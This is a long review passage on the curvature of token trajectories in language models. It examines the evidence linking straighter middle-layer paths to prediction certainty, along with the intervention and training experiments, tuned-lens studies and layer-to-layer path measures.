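King and colleagues compared the two measures token by token in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, which differ in their training text and in how they encode word order. They used LAMBADA passages and 5,815 shorter sentences of 10 to 30 tokens, and left out the first six tokens of each text.

In both models, curvature best predicts entropy at roughly the layers where trajectories are straightest. In GPT-2 XL, average curvature is lowest around layer 23 of 48. The correlation between curvature and entropy rises towards the same depth and peaks at about 0.15. The peak stays in the middle layers for windows of one, two, five or ten angles.

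A correlation of 0.15 means curvature accounts for about 2% of the variation in entropy. If both quantities follow bell curves, the token with the more curved context in a randomly chosen pair has the higher entropy about 55% of the time. Curvature is therefore a poor guide to the model's certainty about any particular token. King and colleagues attribute the weak correlation partly to the measure, which reduces a path through more than a thousand dimensions to a single number.

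They fitted the relation on nine tenths of the tokens and tested it on the rest, ten times over. With one predictor and many tokens, overfitting was unlikely anyway. Dependence between tokens is a bigger concern, since neighbouring tokens share two of their three angles. The error bars come from the variation between the ten test sets, so this dependence may make them too narrow.

### What the controls cover

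A word's frequency helps predict entropy even without curvature. Many words could follow a common word such as "the", for example. To control for this, King and colleagues had each model write 1,000 sequences of 30 tokens and averaged its predicted probabilities to estimate how common each token is. They then compared how well entropy could be predicted from frequency alone and from frequency and curvature together. They plot the improvement but don't state its size.

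Such gains look small even when the two predictors are unrelated, because the squares of their correlations add, not the correlations themselves. If frequency alone had a correlation of 0.3 with entropy, adding an unrelated predictor with a correlation of 0.15 would raise the combined correlation only to 0.34.

The average lengths of recent vectors and recent steps had a weaker relation with entropy than curvature did, or one that emerged only in later layers. The comparison with vector length is not quite fair, because King and colleagues average over the three tokens before the current one. This leaves out the current token's vector, which the model predicts from and which curvature includes.

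They report no control for a token's position in the text. Hosseini and colleagues found that longer context straightened middle-layer trajectories on the grid task, and a model usually becomes more certain as it reads more of a text. Curvature and entropy could therefore correlate only because both fall as a passage goes on. Adding position to the regression would be a simple way to check this.

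The slow-context explanation of the 2023 results applies here too. For example, curvature and entropy could both be low partway through a familiar phrase, even if the model never extrapolates.

### When the link appears in training

King and colleagues measured six published checkpoints of Pythia, taken at 0%, 0.007%, 0.07%, 0.7%, 7% and 70% of a training run of 300 billion tokens. In the first three, curvature is about the same in every layer and only weakly correlated with entropy. By 0.7%, curvature has dropped substantially in the early and middle layers, and its correlation with entropy has risen sharply. The correlation keeps growing, and by 70% the pattern of curvature across layers closely resembles that of the finished model.

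The change happens between 210 million and 2.1 billion tokens of training. Training updates Pythia's weights about once every two million tokens, so the change falls between roughly the 100th and 1,000th updates. No checkpoint was measured inside that interval, so the data can't show whether the dip in curvature or the link to entropy came first.

The two changes would coincide to some extent whatever role curvature plays. A newly initialised model gives all of its roughly 50,000 tokens nearly equal probability, so the entropy is about 15.6 bits in every context. No measure can predict meaningful differences in entropy until the model has learned to make more confident predictions in some contexts than in others. The timing fits the straightening hypothesis, but it would also fit if the two changes were separate consequences of learning to predict text.

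### Moving one point of the trajectory

To get stronger evidence about causation, King and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed the trajectory. They ran LAMBADA passages through each model up to a middle layer (layer 21 in GPT-2 XL and layer 11 of 32 in Pythia-2.8B). They then added a small vector δ to the current token's vector x_k, left all other activations at that layer unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. The length of δ was always a fifth of the distance from x_k to the next token's vector.

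Each nudge changes the contextual curvature by ΔC and the entropy by ΔH. For every token, they tried 300 random nudges and computed the correlation between ΔC and ΔH, then averaged the correlations over tokens. They repeated this with five ways of choosing the direction.

| Family | Where the direction of the nudge comes from | Reliable link between ΔC and ΔH |
|---|---|---|
| Full space | anywhere in activation space | no |
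| Random subspace | a random plane | no |
| Activation subspace | the two directions in which activations vary most across the data | no |
| Trajectory subspace | the two directions in which this text's own steps vary most | yes |
| Planar | the plane of the two most recent steps | yes, the strongest |

In the prompt "When I got home, the", for example, one nudge to the vector for the final "the" raised both curvature and entropy, and another lowered both. The results were similar when the subspaces had five or ten dimensions instead of two.

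The changes in curvature are slight. Moving x_k affects only the last of the three angles. If the steps have equal length, moving x_k by a fifth of a step turns the last step by at most 11.5 degrees, so contextual curvature changes by less than 4 degrees.

### Why other directions show no link

King and colleagues conclude from the three null results that the model's predictions are robust to curvature changes outside the trajectory. At least two of those results have a simpler, geometric explanation.

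A small nudge δ changes curvature by ΔC ≈ a · δ and entropy by ΔH ≈ g · δ, where a and g are the gradients of curvature and entropy. If δ is equally likely to point in any direction within a subspace, the correlation between ΔC and ΔH equals the cosine of the angle between the projections of a and g onto that subspace.

The vector a always lies in the plane of the last two steps, because a small move out of that plane hardly changes the angle between them. The vector g can point anywhere. This gives

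full-space correlation = planar correlation × (length of g within the plane / length of g)

If g is spread evenly over GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, the ratio in brackets is about √(2/1600), or 0.035. A planar correlation of 0.3 would then shrink to 0.01 in the full space, and correlations in random planes would shrink for the same reason. These two families would therefore show almost no correlation even in a model whose entropy rose whenever curvature did, because nudges off the trajectory barely change curvature but change entropy for many unrelated reasons.

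Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) find in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* that only a small set of directions at each layer matters much to the output, and that moving along many others barely changes it. This is a related reason to expect random directions to have little effect.

King and colleagues noticed that the families change curvature by different amounts, so they weighted the samples to give all five a similar spread of |ΔC|. This doesn't remove the dilution, because the unrelated changes in entropy remain. The matching is also incomplete, because the procedure keeps every weight between 1/10 and 10, while planar nudges in GPT-2 XL vary the last angle about 28 times as much as full-space ones. The largest changes in curvature therefore probably still dominate the planar correlation.

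The positive results are more informative. In a plane, ΔC and ΔH will usually correlate strongly for any single token, but the correlation could be positive or negative. The average is reliably positive, so entropy tends to rise in the direction that raises curvature.

### Curvature or content

Raising the curvature this way also makes the current token's vector, x_k, more like x_(k−2), the vector from two tokens earlier. The last angle is the turn at x_(k−1), and if the length of the last step stays the same, this turn becomes sharper only when x_k moves closer to x_(k−2).

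For three points in an equilateral triangle, where the turn is 120 degrees, the nudge that raises curvature fastest replaces x_k with approximately

0.88 x_k − 0.12 x_(k−1) + 0.23 x_(k−2)

The later layers then predict from a vector that contains less of the current token and more of an older one. This could make the model less certain even if no part of it extrapolates a trajectory. The opposite nudge strengthens the current token's contribution and moves the vector away from the older token, so it could make the model more certain. The content explanation therefore predicts an effect with the same sign as the curvature explanation does.

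Experiments on the smallest GPT-2 model suggest that the effect of a nudge depends heavily on whether it involves the token's own activation. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) nudged activations at layer 6 and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Directions that subtracted the token's own activation changed the probabilities more, on average, than directions that left it out. Planar nudges generally add or subtract some of that activation, because the last step is the difference between the current activation and the one before.

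Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that from layer 3 onwards the model's prediction error was also more sensitive to differences between real activations than to random directions, even random directions with the same overall statistics as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim found little difference between real directions and these statistically matched ones after removing the token's own activation from both. Either way, purely random directions are a weak baseline for trajectory steps.

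One could test the content explanation by moving x_k the same distance towards the vector from ten tokens earlier instead of two. Both moves would replace part of the current token's vector with an older one, but if the points are roughly independent, the move towards the more distant token would raise curvature only a third as much. If entropy rose equally in both cases, curvature would not be the reason.

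King and colleagues ranked the possible next tokens before and after each nudge. At the middle layers the two rankings stayed similar, which suggests that the nudges left the predictions mostly intact. At late layers of Pythia, planar nudges disrupted the ranking, and the link reversed, so that higher curvature went with lower entropy. They attribute the reversal to damage to the output rather than a real effect of geometry. At early layers, the nudges had negligible effects.

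The ranking test is lenient because, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the rank correlation mostly reflects the order of tokens the model would almost never choose. Swapping the two most likely tokens would change the correlation by less than one part in a trillion. Comparing only the top ten or twenty tokens would show more clearly whether a nudge changes the model's certainty or its preferred answer.

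Any such intervention can also push a network into states it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows this for three popular methods. This matters because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains, an altered vector can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares its altered vectors with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. It also compares them with equally large alterations at a neighbouring token, which had a markedly different effect on confidence. King and colleagues report no such comparison. Their nudges are only a fifth of a step long, which makes extreme states less likely but doesn't rule them out.

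### Training with a penalty or a reward for curvature

In the last experiment, King and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. They trained one version only to predict the next token. An "untangled" version also had a penalty on the average angle at layers 7 and 8, and a "tangled" version had the same term with its sign reversed, which rewarded curvature. They trained each version three times from different random starting weights. They added the term to test how changing curvature affects uncertainty, whereas others have used straightening losses to improve planning or accuracy.

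The training changed curvature as intended. In the middle layers, the untangled models had straighter trajectories than the baseline and the tangled models had more curved ones. Entropy was lower in the untangled models on all three test datasets and higher in the tangled models on two of them. King and colleagues describe these shifts as small and show them only in a plot.

All versions reached a similar validation loss, which is the average error on held-out text. The small weight of the curvature term, which rose from 0 to 0.01 during training, helps explain why. If the angles were in radians, reducing the curvature of one layer by 20 degrees would lower the training loss by about 0.0035, enough to offset only a very small increase in prediction error. The similar losses therefore don't show that a model's trajectories could become much straighter without making its predictions worse.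 King and colleagues found that the same kind of term at other layers consistently made predictions worse.

There must be some limit to straightening. *ControlJEPA* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a text's final-layer vectors lay exactly on one line, all the model's predictions for that text would come from a family with at most two parameters. A curvature penalty in the middle layers is less restrictive, because later layers can bend the trajectory again.

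### Lower entropy at the same loss

Entropy can change while the loss stays the same because, as King and colleagues point out, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If that probability is 1/2, the loss is 1 bit however the model distributes the other half. The entropy is 1 bit if the other half goes to a single wrong token, and 2.5 bits if it is spread evenly over eight wrong tokens.

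Over a large body of text, the model has less freedom to change its entropy independently of its loss, because tokens that are wrong in one place are right in another. If a model's probabilities match how often tokens occur, its average entropy equals its average loss. A penalty that lowers entropy without changing the loss must change how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The untangled model is overconfident if the baseline was well matched, but better matched than the baseline if the baseline was too cautious.

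In their summary for ICML, the conference where they presented the work, King and colleagues say that the penalty slightly reduces uncertainty "without hurting accuracy". That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that the reduction is a benefit. They leave open whether the penalty improves calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Comparing average entropy with average loss on the validation text would give a first answer.

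### Testing only the sentences that responded

The entropy results cover only sentences whose trajectories were straighter than the baseline in the untangled models and more curved than the baseline in the tangled ones. King and colleagues selected these sentences to make sure that the training had a consistent effect across the test set.

Selecting sentences by their curvature weakens the experiment because it could produce the predicted result even if the penalty did nothing. If three models differed only by chance, their curvatures would still fall in the required order for one sentence in six. If curvature and entropy also tend to vary together between models, for whatever reason, entropy would tend to follow the same order in those sentences, and this correlation would look like an effect of training. Comparing the models on all sentences would show what the penalty does.

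The penalty shifted average curvature, so chance alone is unlikely to explain which sentences passed. But King and colleagues don't say what share of the sentences they kept. They could settle the question by reporting the entropy of every sentence, including those they dropped, as a drug trial reports results for every patient assigned the drug and not only those whose blood pressure fell.

The result of the penalty experiment could also differ in larger models, since its GPT-2 models have vectors of only 768 numbers. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In those with vectors of up to 1,024 numbers, the late layers gradually lost a geometry suited to prediction during training, while models with vectors of at least 2,048 numbers kept it. This loss may matter less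 for the penalty experiment, because the penalty acted on middle layers.

### Related results since April 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments as of early December 2026. A few later papers measure something close enough to compare.

Barenholtz reports that in the smallest GPT-2, the step to a more surprising word aligned less with the direction of the preceding words, with a correlation of −0.10. This correlation is similar in size to the one between curvature and uncertainty and seems to agree with it, but the alignment score ignores whether a step goes forward or backward. If most steps turn back, less alignment means an angle closer to 90 degrees and therefore a straighter path. The result can't count as support until someone recomputes it with the sign included.

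*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) studies trajectories over much longer intervals, with one point per turn of a multi-turn task. In most settings, the model's state tended to reverse direction between turns, more so in tasks that failed. However, failure is not the same as uncertainty, and a trajectory across turns may not behave like one across tokens.

The most informative comparison is with He and colleagues, who found that curvature dips at a sentence's last word, just before surprisal peaks at the first word of the next. This seems at first to contradict King and colleagues, who link straighter paths to more certain predictions.

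However, the two studies assign angles to words differently. He and colleagues' angle at the last word includes the step to the next sentence, which the model has not seen when it makes the prediction. The latest angle available then is the one centred on the second-to-last word, and He and colleagues found that curvature rose just before the end of the sentence. With King and colleagues' timing, a sharper bend seems to come before the harder prediction, although He and colleagues measured this only in the last layer.

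He and colleagues also predicted curvature and surprisal from three measures of processing difficulty based on grammar and word meaning. Adding whether a word ends a sentence improved the prediction of curvature considerably but that of surprisal only slightly. Curvature in their model therefore reflects sentence structure that has little to do with how predictable the words are, which may partly explain its weak correlation with entropy.

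## 2025 to 2026: whether curvature profiles show where prediction is computed

Trajectories are straightest near the middle of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-27B. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that middle layers are special in several ways, but they give little reason to think that models compute the next token in the straightest one. Models seem to build their predictions over most of their depth, and low curvature looks more like a result of earlier processing. If curvature did show where prediction happens, researchers could find the layers that matter for prediction in any open model just by running text through it, without labels or extra training.

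### What the inference assumes

Low curvature can show where a model computes its predictions only if the model uses that low curvature to predict. The 2023 results do not rule out that straightening is a by-product of slowly changing context. If it is, the dip in curvature shows the layers where the model's representation of that context shapes the trajectory most.

The straightest layer is unlikely to be where prediction is computed. In the residual stream, every layer adds its output to the running vectors, so the trajectory at layer 23 reflects the outputs of all 23 layers. A single layer's contribution is the change in curvature between its input and its output. At the lowest point of a smooth profile that change is close to zero, so the straightest layer is among those that alter curvature least. The straightening happens earlier, where the profile falls, which agrees with Hosseini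 and Fedorenko's finding that disabling attention in an early layer reduces straightening in later ones. If the straightening hypothesis is correct and some part of the network extrapolates the straightened path, it must do so after the layers that straightened it, and the minimum marks where straightening ends and extrapolation begins.

The inference also assumes that prediction has one location, at roughly the same depth for every token.

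### The middle-layer dip in other architectures

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of layers. It reports seven measures of representation quality, including curvature, at each layer of three small models processing Wikipedia articles. Pythia-410M is a transformer trained to predict the next token. Mamba-370M is trained on the same task but is a state-space model, which carries a running memory through the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. BERT-base is a transformer trained to fill in masked words using the context on both sides.

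The measures changed markedly in Pythia's middle layers and were more stable in BERT. One caption groups Mamba with Pythia, but another contrasts the two. One would expect the difference between Pythia and BERT if next-token training produces the dip, but the two models also differ in size, training text, and whether a token's vector can draw on later tokens. Training one architecture on both next-token and masked-token prediction would be a cleaner test.

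Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger models had smoother trajectories, as in the GPT-2 family. During Pythia-410M's training, the middle layers changed most and the earliest layers settled quickly.

Skean and colleagues then tested how well each layer's output works as a summary of a text in 32 tasks, such as classifying customers' questions or clustering scientific papers by topic. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains of 2 to 16 percentage points. In Pythia-410M, layers with lower curvature did better, and curvature was among the measures most strongly related to performance, out of the seven tested. In BERT, two other measures were most strongly related to performance.

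A correlation across the layers of one model is easy to obtain, because both quantities change smoothly with depth and reverse direction in the middle layers. The tasks also don't involve predicting the next word. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer does worse because it can become too specialised for next-token prediction, the pretraining task. If so, the middle layers would hold good general-purpose summaries, and the work most specific to prediction would happen at the end of the network.

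They found a similar contrast between image models. Accuracy rose through to the final layers in four vision transformers that don't predict one patch after another, but peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts an image's next patch. They conclude that this step-by-step prediction, and not language, causes the special behaviour of middle layers. For the image models, they report accuracy, entropy and invariance, but not curvature.

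### A dip in entropy is not a dip in curvature

Skean and colleagues argue that one quantity, matrix-based entropy, ties their measures together. To compute it for a text, one takes the dot product of every pair of token vectors, arranges these in a square table, finds the table's eigenvalues, and divides them by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂, and so on. The entropy is

S = −Σ p_i ln p_i

The entropy is 0 if all the vectors lie along one direction, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if ten tokens spread evenly over ten directions. In Pythia, it dips in the middle layers. If it measured the same thing as curvature, this dip and the dip in curvature would reflect the same change in the representations.

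Entropy and curvature can vary independently. Reordering the token vectors can turn a straight trajectory into a jagged one, but it leaves the eigenvalues, and therefore the entropy, unchanged. Adding the same vector to every token vector can change the entropy but not the curvature, because the added vector cancels in the difference vectors but not in the dot products. For example, suppose ten token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Adding a shared vector of length 3, perpendicular to them all, lowers the entropy from 2.3 to 0.5 but leaves the curvature at 120 degrees. A low point in entropy at the depth where trajectories are straightest may therefore have a cause other than straightening, such as a large component that all tokens share.

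### Where the next token can be read

A more direct way to locate prediction is to read it from each layer. The simplest tool, the logit lens, feeds a middle layer's vector into the model's output stage. It usually works badly before the last layers, because earlier layers encode information along different directions. A tuned lens first corrects the vector h with a matrix A and an offset b, trained separately for each layer, so the output stage receives (I + A)h + b.

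Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained such lenses for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In two 32-billion-parameter models, the lens's top prediction at layer 1 matched the model's final prediction at about 20% of positions, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens. With the logit lens, there were almost no matches until near the final layer.

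They also tracked which directions of the vector the matrix A changes most, and how much these directions overlap between neighbouring layers. The overlap rises, levels off and falls again, which splits the network into three phases:

| Phase | Average share of depth | What the layers do |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | collect candidate tokens; the eventual choice leads at 20% of positions at first and 35% by the end |
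| Middle | 59% | narrow down the candidates without spreading into more dimensions |
| Late | 21% | write the winner along the direction that the output stage reads |

Most of the extra layers in deeper models are in the middle phase, about 89% of them in Qwen2.5 and 62% in OLMo2. This is the best available support for the inference that curvature shows where prediction is computed, because much of the choice of prediction happens in that phase, and GPT-2 XL's straightest layer, at about 48% of depth, would fall inside it. However, the phase is so long that a layer picked at random would also fall inside it 59% of the time. The lens detects part of the prediction well before the middle and its final form well after.

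A lens shows what a trained map can extract from a layer, which may be more than the model uses. Some correct early predictions probably also reflect how common a token is, not the context. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which also uses tuned lenses, early layers favour common tokens as statistical guesses, and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context. Predictions of function words and punctuation settle in early to middle layers, while those of nouns and verbs settle much later.

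That difference suggests a way to test whether the straightest layer is where a model predicts. If it is, curvature should reach its minimum at an earlier layer for tokens that lead up to an easy function word than for tokens that lead up to a noun. Averaging curvature over whole texts hides any such shift. King and colleagues already have a curvature value for each token, so they could sort the values by the kind of word that follows. It would also be useful to measure curvature only in the directions that the lens reads, since a trajectory could be fairly straight in those directions and irregular in others.

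### Why trajectories bend again near the output

The rise in curvature after the middle layers might suggest that the model has finished predicting. It could equally come from writing the prediction down, as Hosseini and Fedorenko suggested. Suppose a middle-layer trajectory has an angle of c₀ and an average squared step length of S, and later layers add a component of variance M for each predicted word, unrelated from one token to the next. The new angle follows from the same reasoning as the noise formula in the first section:

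cos c = (S cos c₀ − M) / (S + 2M)

In this example, with M equal to S, producing the prediction raises curvature from 112 to 117 degrees without disturbing the original path. Lombardo and colleagues give this account some support, since the updates in their late phase are large and confined to few dimensions. They didn't measure curvature, and nobody has yet checked how much of the rise these updates explain.

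### What interventions at one depth can show

The main evidence that curvature profiles show where prediction is computed is that three effects all appear in the middle layers: curvature dips, its link to entropy is strongest, and longer context straightens trajectories. These findings support one another less than they seem to, because a layer that tracks the current phrase well could show all three as the context becomes more informative, even if later layers make the prediction.

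Interventions could separate these possibilities, but King and colleagues chose the middle layers for their main experiment because the profile made them suspect extrapolation there. Shifting the vector at layer 21 of GPT-2 XL doesn't change earlier layers, so any effect on the output arises in layers 22 to 48. The positive result therefore shows that later layers respond to the altered vector, which implies that the prediction was not complete at layer 21.

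The checks at other depths don't provide a fair comparison, because nudges of the same relative size had negligible effects in early layers and damaged the output in late ones. Scaling the nudges so that each layer's output changed by the same amount would make the depths comparable.

The training experiment has a similar limit, because it tests how well a layer tolerates a change in curvature rather than the layer's role in prediction. A curvature penalty made predictions worse when applied outside the middle layers, so King and colleagues consider the middle layers the easiest to reshape without harming prediction.

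### Predictable parts and slow parts

Work on a single middle layer suggests what its straighter component might contain. Lubana and colleagues used their tool to separate the predictable and novel parts of each vector at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B. To find out what these parts correspond to, they also split the activations into slow and fast changes along the text, with equal energy in each half, and compared the halves with the tool's two parts using a similarity score from 0 to 1.

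| | Similarity to slow changes | Similarity to fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The smooth component that Lubana and colleagues connect with straightening is thus mostly the slow one, and it carries information beyond the topic. In 50 short stories that another model wrote for the test, the predictable parts were more alike within an event than across events. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, the predictable parts grouped the words according to the correct reading.

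"Predictable" has a weaker meaning here than in next-token prediction. The tool uses the current token's own vector to select which earlier tokens to draw on, so it doesn't forecast that vector before the token arrives. It finds the information that the vector shares with earlier tokens. A model needs this information to predict well, but having it only prepares the model to choose the next word.

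The size of the predictable part is also a poor guide to its effect on curvature. It accounts for 74% to 81% of the length of the rebuilt vectors but by itself explains only 11% to 17% of their variance. A component that barely changes from token to token can make up most of the vectors and still contribute little to the steps between them. Training the tool at every layer and measuring the angles of the two parts separately would show whether the dip in curvature comes from the predictable part.

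Paths in brain recordings, too, may be straight only because the signals change slowly. In *Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied brain scans of two people who heard the same ten-minute story ten times. The study was a smaller forerunner of the 2026 study with nine listeners. They averaged the activity of each of four brain areas into one signal and, as in the later study, estimated its persistence φ, which is higher for straighter paths. In both listeners, φ was lower in auditory cortex than in the other three areas, which handle later stages of language processing. This upward trend from auditory cortex to the later areas remained when they compared only parts of each area with similar signal quality.

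By this measure, the brain's trajectories grow straighter towards the higher areas, without the late return to higher curvature seen in language models. This does not establish that the higher areas are where prediction is computed, because φ captures only persistence, as in the 2026 study, and earlier studies had already shown that higher areas combine information over longer spans.

### Paths from layer to layer

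Studies of layer-to-layer paths follow one representation down through the network, so they seem better suited to finding where something happens. They measure how sharply successive layers change the direction of their updates. Many also use the length-to-chord ratio. For a representation that passes through the points h_0, h_1, …, h_L, it is

R = (‖h_1 − h_0‖ + ‖h_2 − h_1‖ + … + ‖h_L − h_(L−1)‖) / ‖h_L − h_0‖

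Two equal steps at a right angle have a ratio R of 2/√2, or about 1.41, and a path that returns almost to its start has a very large R. Like curvature, R needs a baseline, because it grows with the number of layers even when the updates are random. If L equal steps go in random directions in a high-dimensional space, the path ends about √L step lengths from its start, so R is about √L.

Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, compared real paths with random ones of this kind. For one word in each of 100 sentences, they kept the step lengths between layers and randomised the directions, 1,000 times per word. In the 24-layer BERT-large, the average ratio was 10.07, against 4.72 for the random paths. With equal steps, a ratio of 10.07 would mean that the representation ends only 2.4 steps from where it began. Yet of the 2,300 turns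 in that model, 527 were below 80 degrees and only 106 were above 100. Neighbouring layers thus often move the representation in similar directions, while more distant layers reverse each other's changes, a pattern that an average turning angle would not show.

The random paths are an easy baseline to beat. In 768 dimensions, random directions almost never give an angle outside the range from 80 to 100 degrees, so the expected count is zero. Real updates vary more along some directions than others, which alone spreads the angles. The result shows that updates have structure, but it doesn't require the curved geometry, modelled on general relativity, that Di Sipio and colleagues propose. In one of their two experiments, the ratio for the small DeBERTaV3 was slightly below the ratio for random paths, although they describe every comparison as significant. All their models are encoders like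 BERT, which don't predict the next token.

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) studied next-token predictors and related the path's curvature to the kind of task. They wrote 150 prompts, 30 in each of five families, and averaged each prompt's token vectors at each layer before measuring the angles.

| Model | Lexical variations | Multi-step reasoning | Layers with the sharpest turns |
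|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 0.31 radians (18°) | 0.78 radians (45°) | 2–5 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) | 0.29 radians (17°) | 0.83 radians (48°) | 5–10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) | 0.27 radians (15°) | 0.71 radians (41°) | 5–9 |

Analogies fell in between, at 0.54 to 0.61 radians. Pandey and colleagues suggest that turning reflects how much computation a task needs. They also suggest that the sharpest turns, at roughly 20% to 45% of depth, occur in the layers that copy patterns from the context and look up facts.

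The controls that Pandey and colleagues ran don't rule out simpler explanations. The difference between prompt families nearly vanished in an untrained copy of each model, and shuffling the layers also removed it. These results show that the pattern depends on trained weights in their proper order, but not that reasoning causes it, because a trained model also responds to a prompt's length, punctuation and vocabulary. The prompts ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and Pandey and colleagues don't mention matching the families for length. They also describe using the final content token for prompts about a single word and the average over all tokens for the rest, which could by itself create differences between families.

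Prompt length can greatly affect measured curvature when representations are averaged over tokens. Suppose each layer's update to a token is the sum of a shared part and a token-specific part. The shared part has length 1 and always points the same way, while the specific part has length 3 and a random direction at every layer. A single token's path turns by 84 degrees per layer, but the average of 5 tokens turns by 69 degrees and the average of 15 by 51, because averaging cancels the specific parts. In this example longer prompts look straighter, so extra length would hide an effect of reasoning. If the shared part changed direction more than the specific parts, extra length would exaggerate the effect. Averaging may also help explain why the angles measured on token averages are so much smaller than those of single words in BERT-base, where 96% of turns lay between 80 and 100 degrees.

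Another reason for caution is that the caption of one plot in the paper, on how the paths of ambiguous words separate, describes the plotted ratio as coming from "mock data". The values in that plot are close to the ones in the text. The numbers are provisional until someone reruns the whole analysis, which is possible because Pandey and colleagues have released their code.

Di Sipio and colleagues matched prompts more closely by comparing "They went to the river bank yesterday" with versions that lacked either "river" or "yesterday", and measured the path of "bank". In BERT-base, removing "river" changed the turning angles by an average of 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), and removing "yesterday" changed them by 0.02. Both effects are much smaller than the differences between whole families of prompts. The comparison holds nearly everything else constant, although "river" is right next to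 "bank" and removing it shifts the position of "bank". *Curved Inference* (2025) also studies how changing the concern expressed by particular tokens bends the path. It notes that a representation can turn sharply without moving far, so the angle alone is a poor measure of how much a layer does.

He and colleagues found that both kinds of curvature dip at the last word of a sentence in Qwen3-4B, and the length-to-chord ratio dips there too. The layer-to-layer measures don't involve the next word, so they avoid the timing problem that affects the token-to-token angle. But He and colleagues average each word's vectors with those of any attached punctuation, and a sentence's last word nearly always carries a full stop, so the dip could come from the full stop. Comparing these words with words before a comma would help test this. The study also averages layer curvature over the whole network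 and takes token-to-token curvature only from the last layer, so it doesn't show at what depth either effect arises.

None of these studies shows where a model predicts the next token. A sharp turn in a layer-to-layer path means that the updates have changed direction, which can happen for many reasons. Curvature is also interpreted in opposite ways. Pandey and colleagues associate computation with the most curved part of one kind of path, while the inference from curvature profiles is that computation is associated with the straightest part of another. The two parts share some of the same layers.

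### Larger and post-trained models

There is little evidence from recent models. Among the studies discussed here, the largest language model with a published curvature profile is Gemma-2-27B, released in 2024. Lombardo and colleagues examined models of up to 32 billion parameters but didn't measure curvature. *Geometry of Divergence* covers Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it uses one point per turn of a task and one fixed layer per model, so it can't provide a curvature profile across layers. Outside researchers can't measure curvature in the strongest models because the companies that own them keep the weights private.

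It is also unclear how the profile is affected by post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Post-training often rewards whole answers instead of next-token predictions, so it could weaken the pressure that supposedly straightens trajectories. Skean and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with a version trained further on mathematics and worked solutions, and found that the latter kept a higher entropy across its tokens, but they don't report its curvature. Several families of open models include base and post-trained versions with the same architecture, so measuring the curvature of both on the same texts would be an easy way to find out.
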